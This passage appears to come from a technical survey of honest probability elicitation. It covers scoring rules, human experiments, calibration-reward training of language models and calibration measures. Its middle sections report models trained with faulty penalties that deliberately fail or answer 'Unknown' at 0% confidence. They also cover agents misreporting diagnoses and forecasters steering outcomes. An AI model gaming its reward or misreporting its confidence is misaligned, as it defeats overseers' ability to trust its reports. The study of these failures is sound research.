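| No details at first, but their own winning chances after each round | 21.7% in the first two rounds, 34.1% in the last two |

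In the group with full information, 85% of participants gave at least one false report. Reports were false 52.8% of the time when the true chance was not 50%, and 24.6% of the time when it was. False reports tended towards the middle. Participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who would misreport.

The payments make a cautious report look attractive. Lowering a report from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. Gaining 15 points for losing 5 seems a good trade to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. The overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%, which costs about eight cents on average. Several participants wrote that they had stayed at or near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

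The most truthful group knew the least about the payments, so the details of the rule cannot explain its honesty. These participants may have believed the statement that honesty would pay, or simply done what the experimenters asked. Only one of the 60 wanted to see the details afterwards.

The published version, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022), adds that when people chose directly among the rule's incentives, most did not pick the theoretically best option. Matching probabilities may have the same problem. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found more false reports when people could see the incentives of a random-draw method, and attributed the increase to misunderstanding.

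### Asking an agent about its own decision

If an evaluator rewards an agent for reporting how likely its own diagnosis is to be right, the reward can affect the diagnosis. Suppose the agent must name one of four diseases and believes that their probabilities are 40%, 30%, 30% and 0%. The evaluator offers one prize, and a random draw decides how the agent can win it. With probability 1/4 the agent wins if its diagnosis is correct, and with probability 3/4 the binarized rule applies to its stated confidence. The agent has a 67% chance of winning if it names the likeliest disease and reports 40%, but a 75% chance if it names the impossible disease and reports 0%, so it can gain by giving a diagnosis it knows is wrong.

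Matching probabilities avoid this problem here. The bet now pays if the diagnosis is correct, so an honest agent with confidence p wins with probability (1 + p²)/2 when the evaluator rewards the report. This probability rises with p, so the agent does best by naming the disease it considers most likely.

Pęski and Stewart ask which questions an evaluator can pay for without distorting either the decision or the answer. They show that if the agent also gets half credit for a near miss, and the problem has at least four possible answers, no payment scheme works for asking whether the agent's answer is exactly right. When only exact answers earn credit, two answers that tie for best are equally likely to be right, but with partial credit, two answers can tie on expected credit even though their chances of being exactly right differ. One answer's chance can change while the other's stays the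 same, and no payment for the report can preserve all such ties.

The evaluator can always reward the agent for accurately reporting its expected regret, the credit it expects to lose compared with the best answer in hindsight. The agent cannot change what the best answer is, so it can reduce its regret only by choosing a better answer. The evaluator can also safely ask questions whose answers do not depend on the agent's choice, such as whether the patient has a particular disease. These results apply to decisions whose payoffs the evaluator knows. If the agent has private reasons for preferring one diagnosis, the evaluator cannot work out its regret.

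### When a reward is worth more in one state

Karni (1999) and Jaffray and Karni (1999) offer ways to recover a belief even if utility depends on the state. According to Tsakas, these are the only earlier elicitation mechanisms that do so. Karni's mechanism and one of Jaffray and Karni's assume that utility is bounded in each state, and the beliefs they recover get closer to the true belief as the rewards grow.

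Large rewards can bring an agent's report closer to its belief. Suppose a reward of x has utility x/(x + 1) if the patient is ill and x/(x + 3) if the patient is healthy. A prize of 1 is then worth 0.5 if the patient is ill and 0.25 if the patient is healthy, so an agent that believes the probability of illness is 0.6 reports 0.75. With a prize of 100, the same agent reports about 0.605, because the prize is worth about 0.99 in one state and 0.97 in the other, both close to the maximum utility of 1.

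This works because the agent's maximum utility is the same in both states. If every reward were worth twice as much when the patient was ill, the agent would report 0.75 however large the prize. An evaluator who uses large rewards this way no longer has to assume that a reward is worth the same in every state, but must assume that the greatest possible utility is the same, which ordinary choices cannot test either. Tsakas objects on more practical grounds that the rewards are either extremely expensive or hypothetical.

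Jaffray and Karni's other mechanism treats the stake as a hidden payment, such as an insurance policy that pays out if the event occurs. The evaluator first finds out the size of the payment, then asks for the event's probability. This doesn't help when the stake isn't a payment, as with a person who cares whether a candidate wins an election or an agent that cares whether a patient is ill.

### Testing the direction of misreporting

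Tsakas tests only whether a report is too high or too low, without recovering the exact belief. The test requires an "influential action", which is something the evaluator can do to make the event more likely. If a Democrat forecasts that the Democratic candidate will win, the action could be a donation to the campaign. The evaluator doesn't need to know how much the donation helps.

1. The agent reports a probability of a Democratic victory under the binarized rule.
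2. The evaluator offers a choice between two coin tosses. With the risky option, heads brings both a prize for the agent and a donation to the campaign, and tails brings neither. With the hedging option, heads brings only the prize and tails only the donation.
3. The evaluator selects one of the two tasks at random, pays for that task alone, and makes a donation only if the coin toss is selected and calls for one.
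4. If the agent preferred the risky option, its report was above its belief. If it preferred the hedging option, its report was below its belief. If it was indifferent, its report was honest.

Under either option, the agent has a 50% chance of the prize and the campaign has a 50% chance of the donation, so the choice does not affect the candidate's prospects. It affects only whether the prize and the donation are awarded together, which matters if the prize is worth more to the agent when the Democrat wins.

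Suppose the agent's belief is 0.6, and the prize has a utility of 2 if the Democrat wins and 1 otherwise. The binarized rule leads it to report 0.75. If the donation would raise its belief to 0.61, the prize has an expected utility of 0.61 × 2 + 0.39 × 1 = 1.61 with the donation and 1.60 without it. The agent therefore prefers the risky option, and the evaluator can conclude that 0.75 was too high. In general, the difference in expected utility is the increase in the agent's belief multiplied by the prize's extra utility if the Democrat wins. That extra utility is positive exactly when the agent over-reports.

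An honest agent with a belief of 0.75 and a prize worth the same either way would have given the same report, but would be indifferent between the two coin tosses. The test can distinguish these agents because the donation changes the probability of the event. The proof that choices cannot reveal a belief applies only to choices that do not change that probability.

Both coins must be exactly fair, or the agent's choice could affect how often the prize or the donation is given. The donation must also matter to the agent only through its effect on the election. In Tsakas's example of a young economist whose paper is under review, the influential action is putting in a good word with the editor. That action would be a poor choice if the economist had ethical objections to lobbying.

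The test may also be weak in practice. In the example, the risky option is better by only 0.005, half the difference between 1.61 and 1.60, so an agent that sometimes makes mistakes could easily choose the other option. A larger donation would make the choice clearer. A single forced choice also doesn't show whether the agent slightly prefers one option or is indifferent, so the evaluator would need to repeat the test, or offer a small bonus for one option, before concluding that a report was honest.

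### What an AI system would have to want

The methods in this section need a prize that the agent values and expects to receive, which is hard to offer a language model. If the model does not value the prize, every report is equally good for it under the binarized rule.

The evaluator can test whether a system wants a prize by offering it a choice between a ticket with a 90% chance of winning the prize and one with a 10% chance. A system that often takes the 10% ticket gives no sign of wanting the prize. Choosing the 90% ticket is only weak evidence that it does, because a language model may have learned that this is the sensible answer.

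Correcting for attitude to risk partly works for AI systems, because an evaluator can compare a system's reports with known probabilities whether or not the system wants anything. But a model told that eight of the ten balls in an urn are red can simply repeat "80%", whereas it has to form its own estimate of the probability that a patient is ill. The evaluator could therefore learn little about the model's reports on patients from its accurate reports about urns.

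The binarized rule and matching probabilities would be useful for a system that wanted the prize and was averse to risk. They would not help with a more likely problem, a medical agent that had learned to value success more when a patient is ill. The Danz experiment also gives a reason to try the simplest method, asking for the system's most accurate estimate without explaining any payments. This may work if the system tends to follow instructions, but it gives no protection against a system that has a reason to mislead.

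Offering large rewards is the least promising approach. An evaluator can easily promise a billion dollars, but that is even harder to believe than a promise of $8.

Tsakas's test addresses the right problem, since it can detect a stake in the event. It can't be used for the diagnosis itself, because the evaluator can't change whether the patient already has the disease. It could be used on a forecast of whether the patient will return to hospital within a month, with an extra nurse visit as the influential action. The system would still have to want the prize, and it would have to believe that the visit might really happen, which is unlikely if it thinks the patient is fictional. A developer training a system can use the score directly as the training reward, which doesn't depend on the system believing a promise.

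## Training AI systems to report honest probabilities

A developer can use a score to train a system even if the system's utility does not depend on the score, because training changes behaviour directly. A score offered to a finished system works only as an incentive. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers the same question many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts with above-average scores more likely.

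Risk aversion also matters less in training. The adjustments follow the average score, so the score acts as a utility that is linear in the reward. In one common version of the algorithm, the adjustments follow the average less closely because each question's scores are divided by their spread, but the two main sets of experiments below left that step out.

However, training selects behaviour that scored well on the training questions, and it need not make the system value the score. A model may learn to write "70%" after the kind of answer that is right 70% of the time just as it learns grammar, without any aim.

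### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess then costs nothing, and neither does unjustified confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence r as well, and subtract the Brier loss from the reward:

c − (r − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

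p × (1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p) × (−r²) = 2pr − r²

The best report is r = p, which gives an expected score of p². This score still rewards accuracy, because p² rises with p. If the diagnostic agent can choose between a diagnosis with a 70% chance of being right and one with a 40% chance, the expected scores for honest reports are 0.49 and 0.16.

The Brier loss alone would not have this effect. An honest agent's expected loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for the 70% diagnosis and zero for a diagnosis that is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues used only this loss to further train a question-answering model, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0%, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to zero.

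### When failing on purpose pays

A logarithmic penalty can have a similar effect even when the reward includes a point for a right answer. An answer that is sure to fail, reported at 0%, earns 0. An answer with a 20% chance of being right, reported honestly, earns on average

0.2 × (1 + ln 0.2) + 0.8 × ln 0.8 ≈ −0.30

The agent therefore does better by failing on purpose. The table gives the expected reward for an honest report under three penalties.

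| Chance of being right | Brier | Brier, doubled | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for avoiding this problem when the penalty is a proper score. A right answer stated with almost no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer stated with the same confidence. The ordinary Brier penalty meets this condition because both answers earn 0. With the doubled penalty, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0, so failing deliberately earns more on average than trying when the chance of success is below 50%. With the logarithmic penalty, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as the stated confidence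 approaches zero, and failing deliberately earns more when the chance of success is below about 65%.

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic penalty on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and was asked to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. After training with the Brier penalty, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time, with almost perfect calibration. After training with the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time.

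Tan and colleagues found the same behaviour on ordinary question sets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. When rewarded only for correctness, the model correctly answered 63% of the easiest questions and 21% of the hardest. The logarithmic penalty reduced these figures to 20% and 2%, and the doubled Brier penalty to 53% and 10%. The ordinary Brier penalty left them almost unchanged. On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, both faulty penalties reduced accuracy to nearly zero. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

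Training does not always produce the behaviour that would score best. On the hardest problems in another mathematics set, BigMath, the model's accuracy was only 32% with the correctness reward, so it would have scored higher under the logarithmic penalty by failing deliberately. With that penalty, its accuracy fell only to 27%. Damani and colleagues also found no deliberate failure when they used the logarithmic penalty on HotpotQA with a larger model. A developer who sees no collapse in accuracy therefore can't conclude that the reward is safe.

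A smaller logarithmic penalty can work. Tan and colleagues multiplied the penalty by about 0.19, so that deliberately failing earns a higher expected reward than trying only when the chance of success is below about 1.3%. Accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained on correctness alone.

### Calibration before and after training

Damani and colleagues trained three models, small by current standards at 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For each question, they removed neither, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. They also trained one of the models on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy, then expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence.

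| Model and training data | Test questions | Before training | Correctness reward | Correctness minus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Other datasets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 16.4%, 0.79 | 61.7%, 0.38 | 61.3%, 0.09 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | Other datasets | 47.8%, 0.48 | 50.8%, 0.48 | 49.3%, 0.20 |
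| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61.1%, 0.34 | 62.7%, 0.36 | 61.8%, 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Other datasets | 62.8%, 0.28 | 65.5%, 0.29 | 65.6%, 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Other datasets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

Compared with the correctness reward, the Brier penalty improved calibration in every row and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. The improvement came mostly from the reward rather than from having the model analyse its uncertainty. Asking the model trained on correctness alone for such an analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even without one.

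In three of the four training runs with the Brier penalty, calibration was much worse on unfamiliar questions. The calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.21, meaning stated confidence and accuracy differed by 21 percentage points on average. On unfamiliar questions, that model also assigned mutually exclusive answers confidences that added up to more than 100%. Qwen3-8B was the exception, with a lower error on the other datasets than on HotpotQA.

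Good calibration after training does not show that a model is reporting a belief. Damani and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model to predict whether another model's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, close to the results for the model that stated its own confidence. A model trained to state its confidence could likewise have learned which kinds of answers tend to be right, and use that information only when stating its confidence.

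Later work is less optimistic about improving accuracy and calibration together. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) varied the weight on the Brier penalty and found that it traded one against the other, with no consistent gain in both. We should expect some loss of accuracy at weights above 1, where a model can get a higher reward by failing on hard questions. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidences cluster on a few values shared by right and wrong answers, even after training with a calibration reward. It proposes reading the confidence from a separate model output that training can adjust directly. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier penalty but also uses the confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

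*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) rewards answers and confidence separately. The confidence reward is the negative distance between the model's stated confidence and a target. The target combines the outcome of the attempt with the success rate of all attempts at the same question. Tan and colleagues point out that this reward is not proper. Suppose 70% of many attempts succeed, the model can't tell which ones, and the target weights the two parts equally. The target is then 0.85 for a success and 0.35 for a failure, and the model earns the highest average reward by reporting 0.85. If the target is the success rate alone, the best report is about 0.7.

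A proper reward can also penalise one kind of error less than another. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that penalise overconfidence less than equally large underconfidence, and others that do the opposite. Models trained on the first kind of reward tended to be more overconfident than models trained on the second.

### When the evaluator is wrong

Training on any of these rewards requires a way to decide whether an answer is right. Suppose training treats doctors' labels as the truth, and for one kind of scan the doctors label 80% of patients as ill when only 30% are. Reporting a probability of 0.8 minimizes the expected Brier loss against those labels, so training pushes the diagnostic agent towards 0.8, even if the agent could work out that the true figure is 0.3.

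Random mistakes also distort probabilities. If doctors mislabel 10% of patients at random, the best report for a patient with a 95% chance of illness is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

Developers often use another model as the judge. A judge may be accurate on a fixed set of answers but fail during training, when the model being trained drifts towards new answers that the judge overrates. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that stayed fairly well calibrated during training. Its developers calibrated it on answers from four other models and then froze it. Its calibration error was 0.074 on the changing answers of the small model they were training, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge. This result is encouraging for questions whose answers can be checked.

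In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the harder problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about facts that its developers can't observe, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They count an answer as honest if the agent considers it the most probable one, so the theorems concern best guesses rather than stated probabilities. They call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation under consideration.

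Their first theorem concerns an evaluator whose mistakes during training the agent can learn to predict. Every robustly capable agent then gives the answer that the evaluator would give, even when it considers another answer more probable. The doctors who overdiagnose on one kind of scan make mistakes of this sort. Randomly mislabelling 10% of patients would not have this effect on best guesses, because the more probable condition would still be the more probable label.

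The other theorem applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Friedl and colleagues use the example of an AI system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, with an engineer supplying the labels. The argument has four steps:

1. One possible goal for the system is to give the true answer, and another is to give the answer that the engineer would give.
2. The engineer labels all the training code correctly, so both goals lead to the same answers in training.
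3. Outside training, the system meets code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, and the two goals lead to different answers.
4. If the training method may produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training code, it may produce one that copies the engineer.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which assumes that training does not favour either of two agents that behave identically in training. Given that assumption, it follows almost immediately that training may produce the wrong one. The theorem does not establish how likely this is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and they might favour honest ones, but a developer would need evidence of that.

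Developers could also reward something other than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest methods that examine a model's internal workings, which the theorem does not rule out, but they do not offer a solution. Better instruments could let evaluators check more answers, just as a telescope let astronomers observe Neptune after they had inferred its existence. However, Friedl and colleagues doubt evaluators will ever be able to observe every fact of interest.

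Some of the assumptions make the developers' task easier. The theorems assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question has a clear meaning for both. The first theorem also assumes that the answer affects nothing except the reward.

If an agent is capable enough and its information determines the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Correct feedback then rewards honesty on the training questions, though the agent may still behave differently on other questions.

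### When a forecast changes the outcome

Proper scores make honesty optimal only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. For these patients, a forecast of 70% or less leaves the risk at 90%, and a higher forecast reduces it to 20%, so no forecast can be accurate.

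A forecast of exactly 70% has the lowest expected Brier loss. At that forecast, the patient receives no extra care and the expected loss is 0.09 + 0.2² = 0.13. Any forecast high enough to trigger extra care has an expected loss above 0.41. A forecaster that aims only to minimize its expected loss would therefore choose 70%, even though the patient is most likely to die without extra care.

When developers train a model on past records, its forecasts can't change the outcomes. Hudson argues that the problem can still arise if the model learns to search for high-scoring forecasts, if developers keep whichever models score best after deployment, or if behavior learned from old records carries over to settings where forecasts can affect outcomes.

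Asking the forecaster for a patient's risk of death with and without extra care, and then choosing the option with the lower risk, can still reward lying. If the true risks are 20% with extra care and 90% without it, honest answers lead to extra care and an expected Brier loss of 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that the risk with extra care is 95%, the patient gets no extra care, and the honest forecast of 90% has an expected loss of only 0.09. The forecaster gains because death is easier to predict when the risk is 90% than when it is 20%.

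As Hudson recounts, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. When the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike makes honest conditional forecasts optimal for a single forecaster in every case.

A score can avoid this result by favouring good outcomes. One such reward is c − (r − c)², where c is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, and r is the predicted chance of survival under the chosen treatment. An honest forecaster expects 0.8² = 0.64 if the patient gets extra care and 0.1² = 0.01 otherwise, so it has no reason to mislead the doctor. Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2020 decision scoring rules generalise the idea by letting the forecaster choose the action and rewarding it in proportion to the decision maker's resulting utility. The decision maker must specify that utility, which is hard if treatments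 also differ in cost, pain or side effects.

Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that accurate conditional forecasts are possible if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. But a doctor could hardly agree to choose a bad treatment at random, and if the chance of choosing it is very small, training needs a lot of data.

Hudson's own solution uses two or more forecasters and scores each one by how much better it does than the others. Neither of two forecasters then gains from steering the doctor towards a predictable outcome, because its rival benefits just as much. For each treatment, the doctor uses the most favourable forecast, and then chooses the treatment that looks best. Suppose two forecasters both claim that the risk with extra care is 95%. The patient gets no extra care and both score 0. If one of them switches to the honest 20%, the patient gets extra care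 and that forecaster beats the other by 0.75² ≈ 0.56, so the joint lie is unstable.

Hudson proves that honesty is an equilibrium under this scheme (no forecaster gains by being the only one to change its report) and that every equilibrium leads to the best action. The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. The scheme gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. In a simple simulated environment, training on the competitive score improved accuracy and could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned. But two agents that both had some other reason to avoid extra care could agree on the false forecast without lowering their scores.

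### Armstrong's honest estimator

Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to get honest estimates from an AI by choosing its utility. Let u be a quantity between 0 and 1, such as whether a patient dies, and let q be the AI's estimate of it. A random process occasionally erases the estimate before anyone reads it. The AI's utility is

2qu − q²

if the erasure happens, and 0 otherwise. If the AI expects u to be Q on average, its expected utility is the probability of erasure multiplied by 2qQ − q². The best estimate is q = Q. The AI gains nothing from influencing its readers, because it receives utility only when there are none.

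When u is either 0 or 1, this formula equals Damani and colleagues' reward. An honest estimate earns Q², so an AI that could influence u by some other route would have an incentive to increase it. That would be dangerous if u were 1 when a patient dies, so the designer should make u equal 1 when the patient survives. With the Brier penalty alone, the AI would have an incentive to make u more predictable, whether that helped or harmed the patient.

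The proposal assumes that the designer can give the AI exactly this utility. It also requires that the estimate doesn't affect the chance of erasure, and that nobody can work out an erased estimate afterwards. Even then, the AI estimates only what would happen if nobody read the estimate. In Hudson's intensive care example, the AI would report a 90% risk of death if patients with erased forecasts get no extra care. A doctor could use that number to decide who needs help, but it would no longer match the patient's risk once the doctor acted on it.

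A developer could do something similar in training by hiding forecasts for a random sample of patients and training only on those patients' outcomes. Those patients might miss care that a forecast would have prompted, and a small sample would provide little data. This method would also train a system to predict, so its forecasts would not reveal the beliefs of a system trained to do something else.

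### Whether the score becomes the system's goal

Armstrong's design starts with an AI that already has the right utility, whereas training has to produce such an AI. Friedl and colleagues contrast an auction, which rewards honest bids each time, with a trained system, which must stay honest when nobody is rewarding it. They show that if two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that could produce any capable agent could produce one with the wrong goal.

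Several versions of the diagnostic agent could earn the same reward in training. One reports its belief because it aims to be honest. Another aims for high scores and may report something else once nobody is scoring it, for example if it also values sounding sure. A third has only learned to attach certain numbers to certain kinds of answers, so its calibration will depend on how closely new patients resemble the old ones. Damani and colleagues found poorer calibration on unfamiliar questions in most of their runs, but this doesn't show which version they trained, since an honest model would also do worse on those questions if it were less able to judge its own accuracy on them.

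The diagnostic agent's forecasts can still be useful if they match outcomes among patients like those it will diagnose. An evaluator has to compare the agent's probabilities with its decisions to find out whether it also relies on them.

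## Calibration measures that hold for every utility

A doctor who uses the diagnostic agent's forecasts may not care whether the agent believes them, as long as they match how often patients turn out to be ill. An evaluator can check this without knowing how much the doctor loses from missed cases and false alarms. Some measures of the stated probabilities still put an upper bound on how much any user can lose by relying on them.

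### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which Damani and colleagues used in their training experiments. To calculate it for the diagnostic agent, we group the forecasts into bins such as 0–10% and 10–20%, then find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the proportion of patients who were ill. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

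Suppose the agent gives 50 patients a 90% probability of illness, and 35 of them (70%) are ill. It gives another 50 a 20% probability, and 10 of them (20%) are ill. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

The measured calibration error depends on the bins. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that changing the number of bins, or switching from equal-width bins to bins with equal numbers of forecasts, can change which method looks best. Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose equal numbers of patients receive forecasts of 61% and 69%, but the true frequencies are 69% for the first group and 61% for the second. A bin from 60% to 70% shows no error. Narrow bins contain few forecasts, so chance creates gaps between the forecasts and the observed frequencies. For fair coin tosses correctly forecast at 50%, the average gap is about 0.12 with ten tosses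 in the bin and about 0.013 with a thousand.

A low ECE also doesn't mean that the forecasts are useful. In the example, 45 of the 100 patients are ill, so a forecast of 45% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, like the constant 30% in Brier's rain example. A doctor with a threshold of 50% would clear all of them and miss all 45 cases. With the agent's forecasts, the same doctor would raise 15 false alarms and miss only 10 cases, even though the agent's ECE is worse.

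### Calibration and refinement

The Brier loss ranks these two sets of forecasts correctly because it is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of illness among the patients who received it. The refinement part is the average of f(1 − f), where f is that frequency, and is small when the forecasts separate patients into groups that are mostly ill or mostly healthy.

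| Forecasts | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 20% | 0.020 | 0.185 | 0.205 |
| 45% for everybody | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| 70% and 20% (recalibrated) | 0 | 0.185 | 0.185 |

The last row replaces the agent's 90% with the observed frequency of 70%. This removes the calibration part and leaves the refinement part unchanged, because the patients are still in the same two groups. In 1973, Murphy split the refinement part further, into the loss from always forecasting the base rate (the overall frequency of illness) minus a term called resolution, which measures how far the groups' frequencies are from the base rate. Here the refinement part is 0.2475 − 0.0625 = 0.185.

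*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that every proper score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the extra loss from using the forecast instead of the group's frequency, and the refinement part is the loss that remains when the frequency is used. Replacing each forecast with its group's frequency therefore gives the lowest possible loss for that grouping under every proper score. The evaluator can make this correction without knowing the user's utility, although frequencies from past patients may not hold for new ones.

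### A proper score as an average over users

We can now see why the Brier loss is twice the average loss of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. As before, a user with threshold q loses 1 − q for a missed case and q for a false alarm. If the agent reports r and the patient is ill, every user with a threshold above r wrongly clears the patient. Adding up their losses gives

∫ᵣ¹ (1 − q) dq = (1 − r)²/2

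If the patient is healthy, every user with a threshold below r wrongly diagnoses the disease, and their losses add up to r²/2. Doubling both amounts gives the Brier loss.

Schervish's 1989 theorem generalises this by giving users with threshold q a weight w(q). The score is then

∫ᵣ¹ (1 − q) w(q) dq if the patient is ill

∫₀ʳ q w(q) dq if the patient is healthy

Under some technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form, apart from terms that don't depend on the report. The Brier loss has w(q) = 2 for every q. The logarithmic loss has w(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. Zero-one loss puts all its weight on users with a threshold of exactly 50%.

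An evaluator who knows roughly which thresholds matter can choose the weights to match. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) uses a family of scores in which the weight on each threshold q is proportional to q^(α−1) × (1 − q)^(β−1). Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier score's even weighting. With α = 2 and β = 4, the weight is greatest at a threshold of 25%, and about 58% of it lies between 10% and 40%, the range suggested earlier for men deciding on a prostate biopsy, compared with 30% for the Brier score.

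### A small Brier loss and a larger loss for one user

An average over users can hide a serious loss for some of them. Suppose 51% of patients are ill and the agent gives every patient a probability of 49%. The Brier loss is only 0.02² = 0.0004 per patient higher than it would be with a forecast of 51%.

A doctor who loses 1 for either kind of error has a threshold of 50%. Acting on the forecast, this doctor clears everyone and loses 0.51 per patient on average. A forecast of 51% would have led the doctor to diagnose everyone and lose 0.49. The forecast therefore adds 0.02 to this doctor's average loss per patient, which is 50 times the increase in the Brier loss. Over 10,000 patients, the doctor makes 200 more wrong decisions, while the total Brier loss rises by only 4.

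The difference arises because the forecast harms only users with thresholds between 49% and 51%. The Brier score averages their losses over all users, most of whom would act the same on either number. If the gap around 50% were half as wide, the doctor's extra loss would halve, but the extra Brier loss would fall to a quarter. Even a very small excess Brier loss can therefore matter to a user whose threshold lies in the gap.

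### U-calibration

To protect every user, an evaluator can look for the user whom the forecasts serve worst. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that each user corresponds to a proper score. The user chooses the best action for a given forecast, and the resulting loss is the forecast's score. This score is proper because no user can gain, on average, by acting on a wrong probability instead of the right one.

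Regret here is the user's total loss from following the forecasts, minus the total loss from always acting on the base rate, which is the best fixed forecast in hindsight. The U-calibration error is the largest regret under any proper score whose values lie between −1 and 1. Without these bounds, scaling up a user's losses would increase the regret by the same factor.

Kleinberg and colleagues show with an example that a good Brier score does not guarantee good decisions. In their example, applied here to 100 patients of whom 50 are ill, an agent reports either 0% or 100% and is right about 80% of the ill patients and 80% of the healthy ones. Its average Brier loss is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. But suppose a doctor loses 9 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm, and so diagnoses anyone whose forecast is above 10%. If the doctor follows the agent, the 10 missed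 cases and 10 false alarms add up to a loss of 100. If the forecast is always 50%, the doctor diagnoses everyone, and the 50 false alarms add up to a loss of only 50.

Users with thresholds between 20% and 80% do better with this agent than with the base rate, and those with lower or higher thresholds do worse. Replacing the Brier score with another score would not solve this problem in general, because for every bounded proper score, Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which the forecasts score as well as the base rate but some other user has substantial regret.

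The definition covers infinitely many scores, but the evaluator can approximate the error well by considering only users who choose between two actions. Kleinberg and colleagues call the simple score for a single threshold V-shaped, and the worst regret under any such score is always between half the U-calibration error and all of it. As the threshold changes, this regret is linear between the values the agent has forecast, so the evaluator only needs to check around those values. If all the users are men with biopsy thresholds between 10% and 40%, the evaluator can check that range alone.

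### Why calibration is enough

Suppose a group of patients all receive the same forecast, and there is a gap between that forecast and the frequency of illness in the group. A user who loses F for a false alarm and M for a missed case will choose the wrong action only if their threshold lies between the forecast and the frequency. The average loss from this mistake is (F + M) times the distance between the threshold and the frequency, so it is at most (F + M) times the gap. Averaging over all groups gives a limit of (F + M) times the ECE. This limit also applies to regret, since choosing the best action for each group is at least as good as choosing one action for everyone.

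Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if a user's utilities lie between −1 and 1, regret is at most four times the calibration error, however many actions the user can choose from. For the agent that forecasts 49% when the frequency is 51%, this limit is 0.08 per patient, and a user with a threshold just above 49% can lose about 0.078.

The limit applies only if the evaluator puts each distinct forecast in its own group. A binned ECE of zero does not guarantee it. In the earlier example with forecasts of 61% and 69%, the bin appears perfectly calibrated, but a doctor with a threshold of 65% clears the patients who are more likely to be ill and diagnoses the others.

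### Why calibration is not necessary

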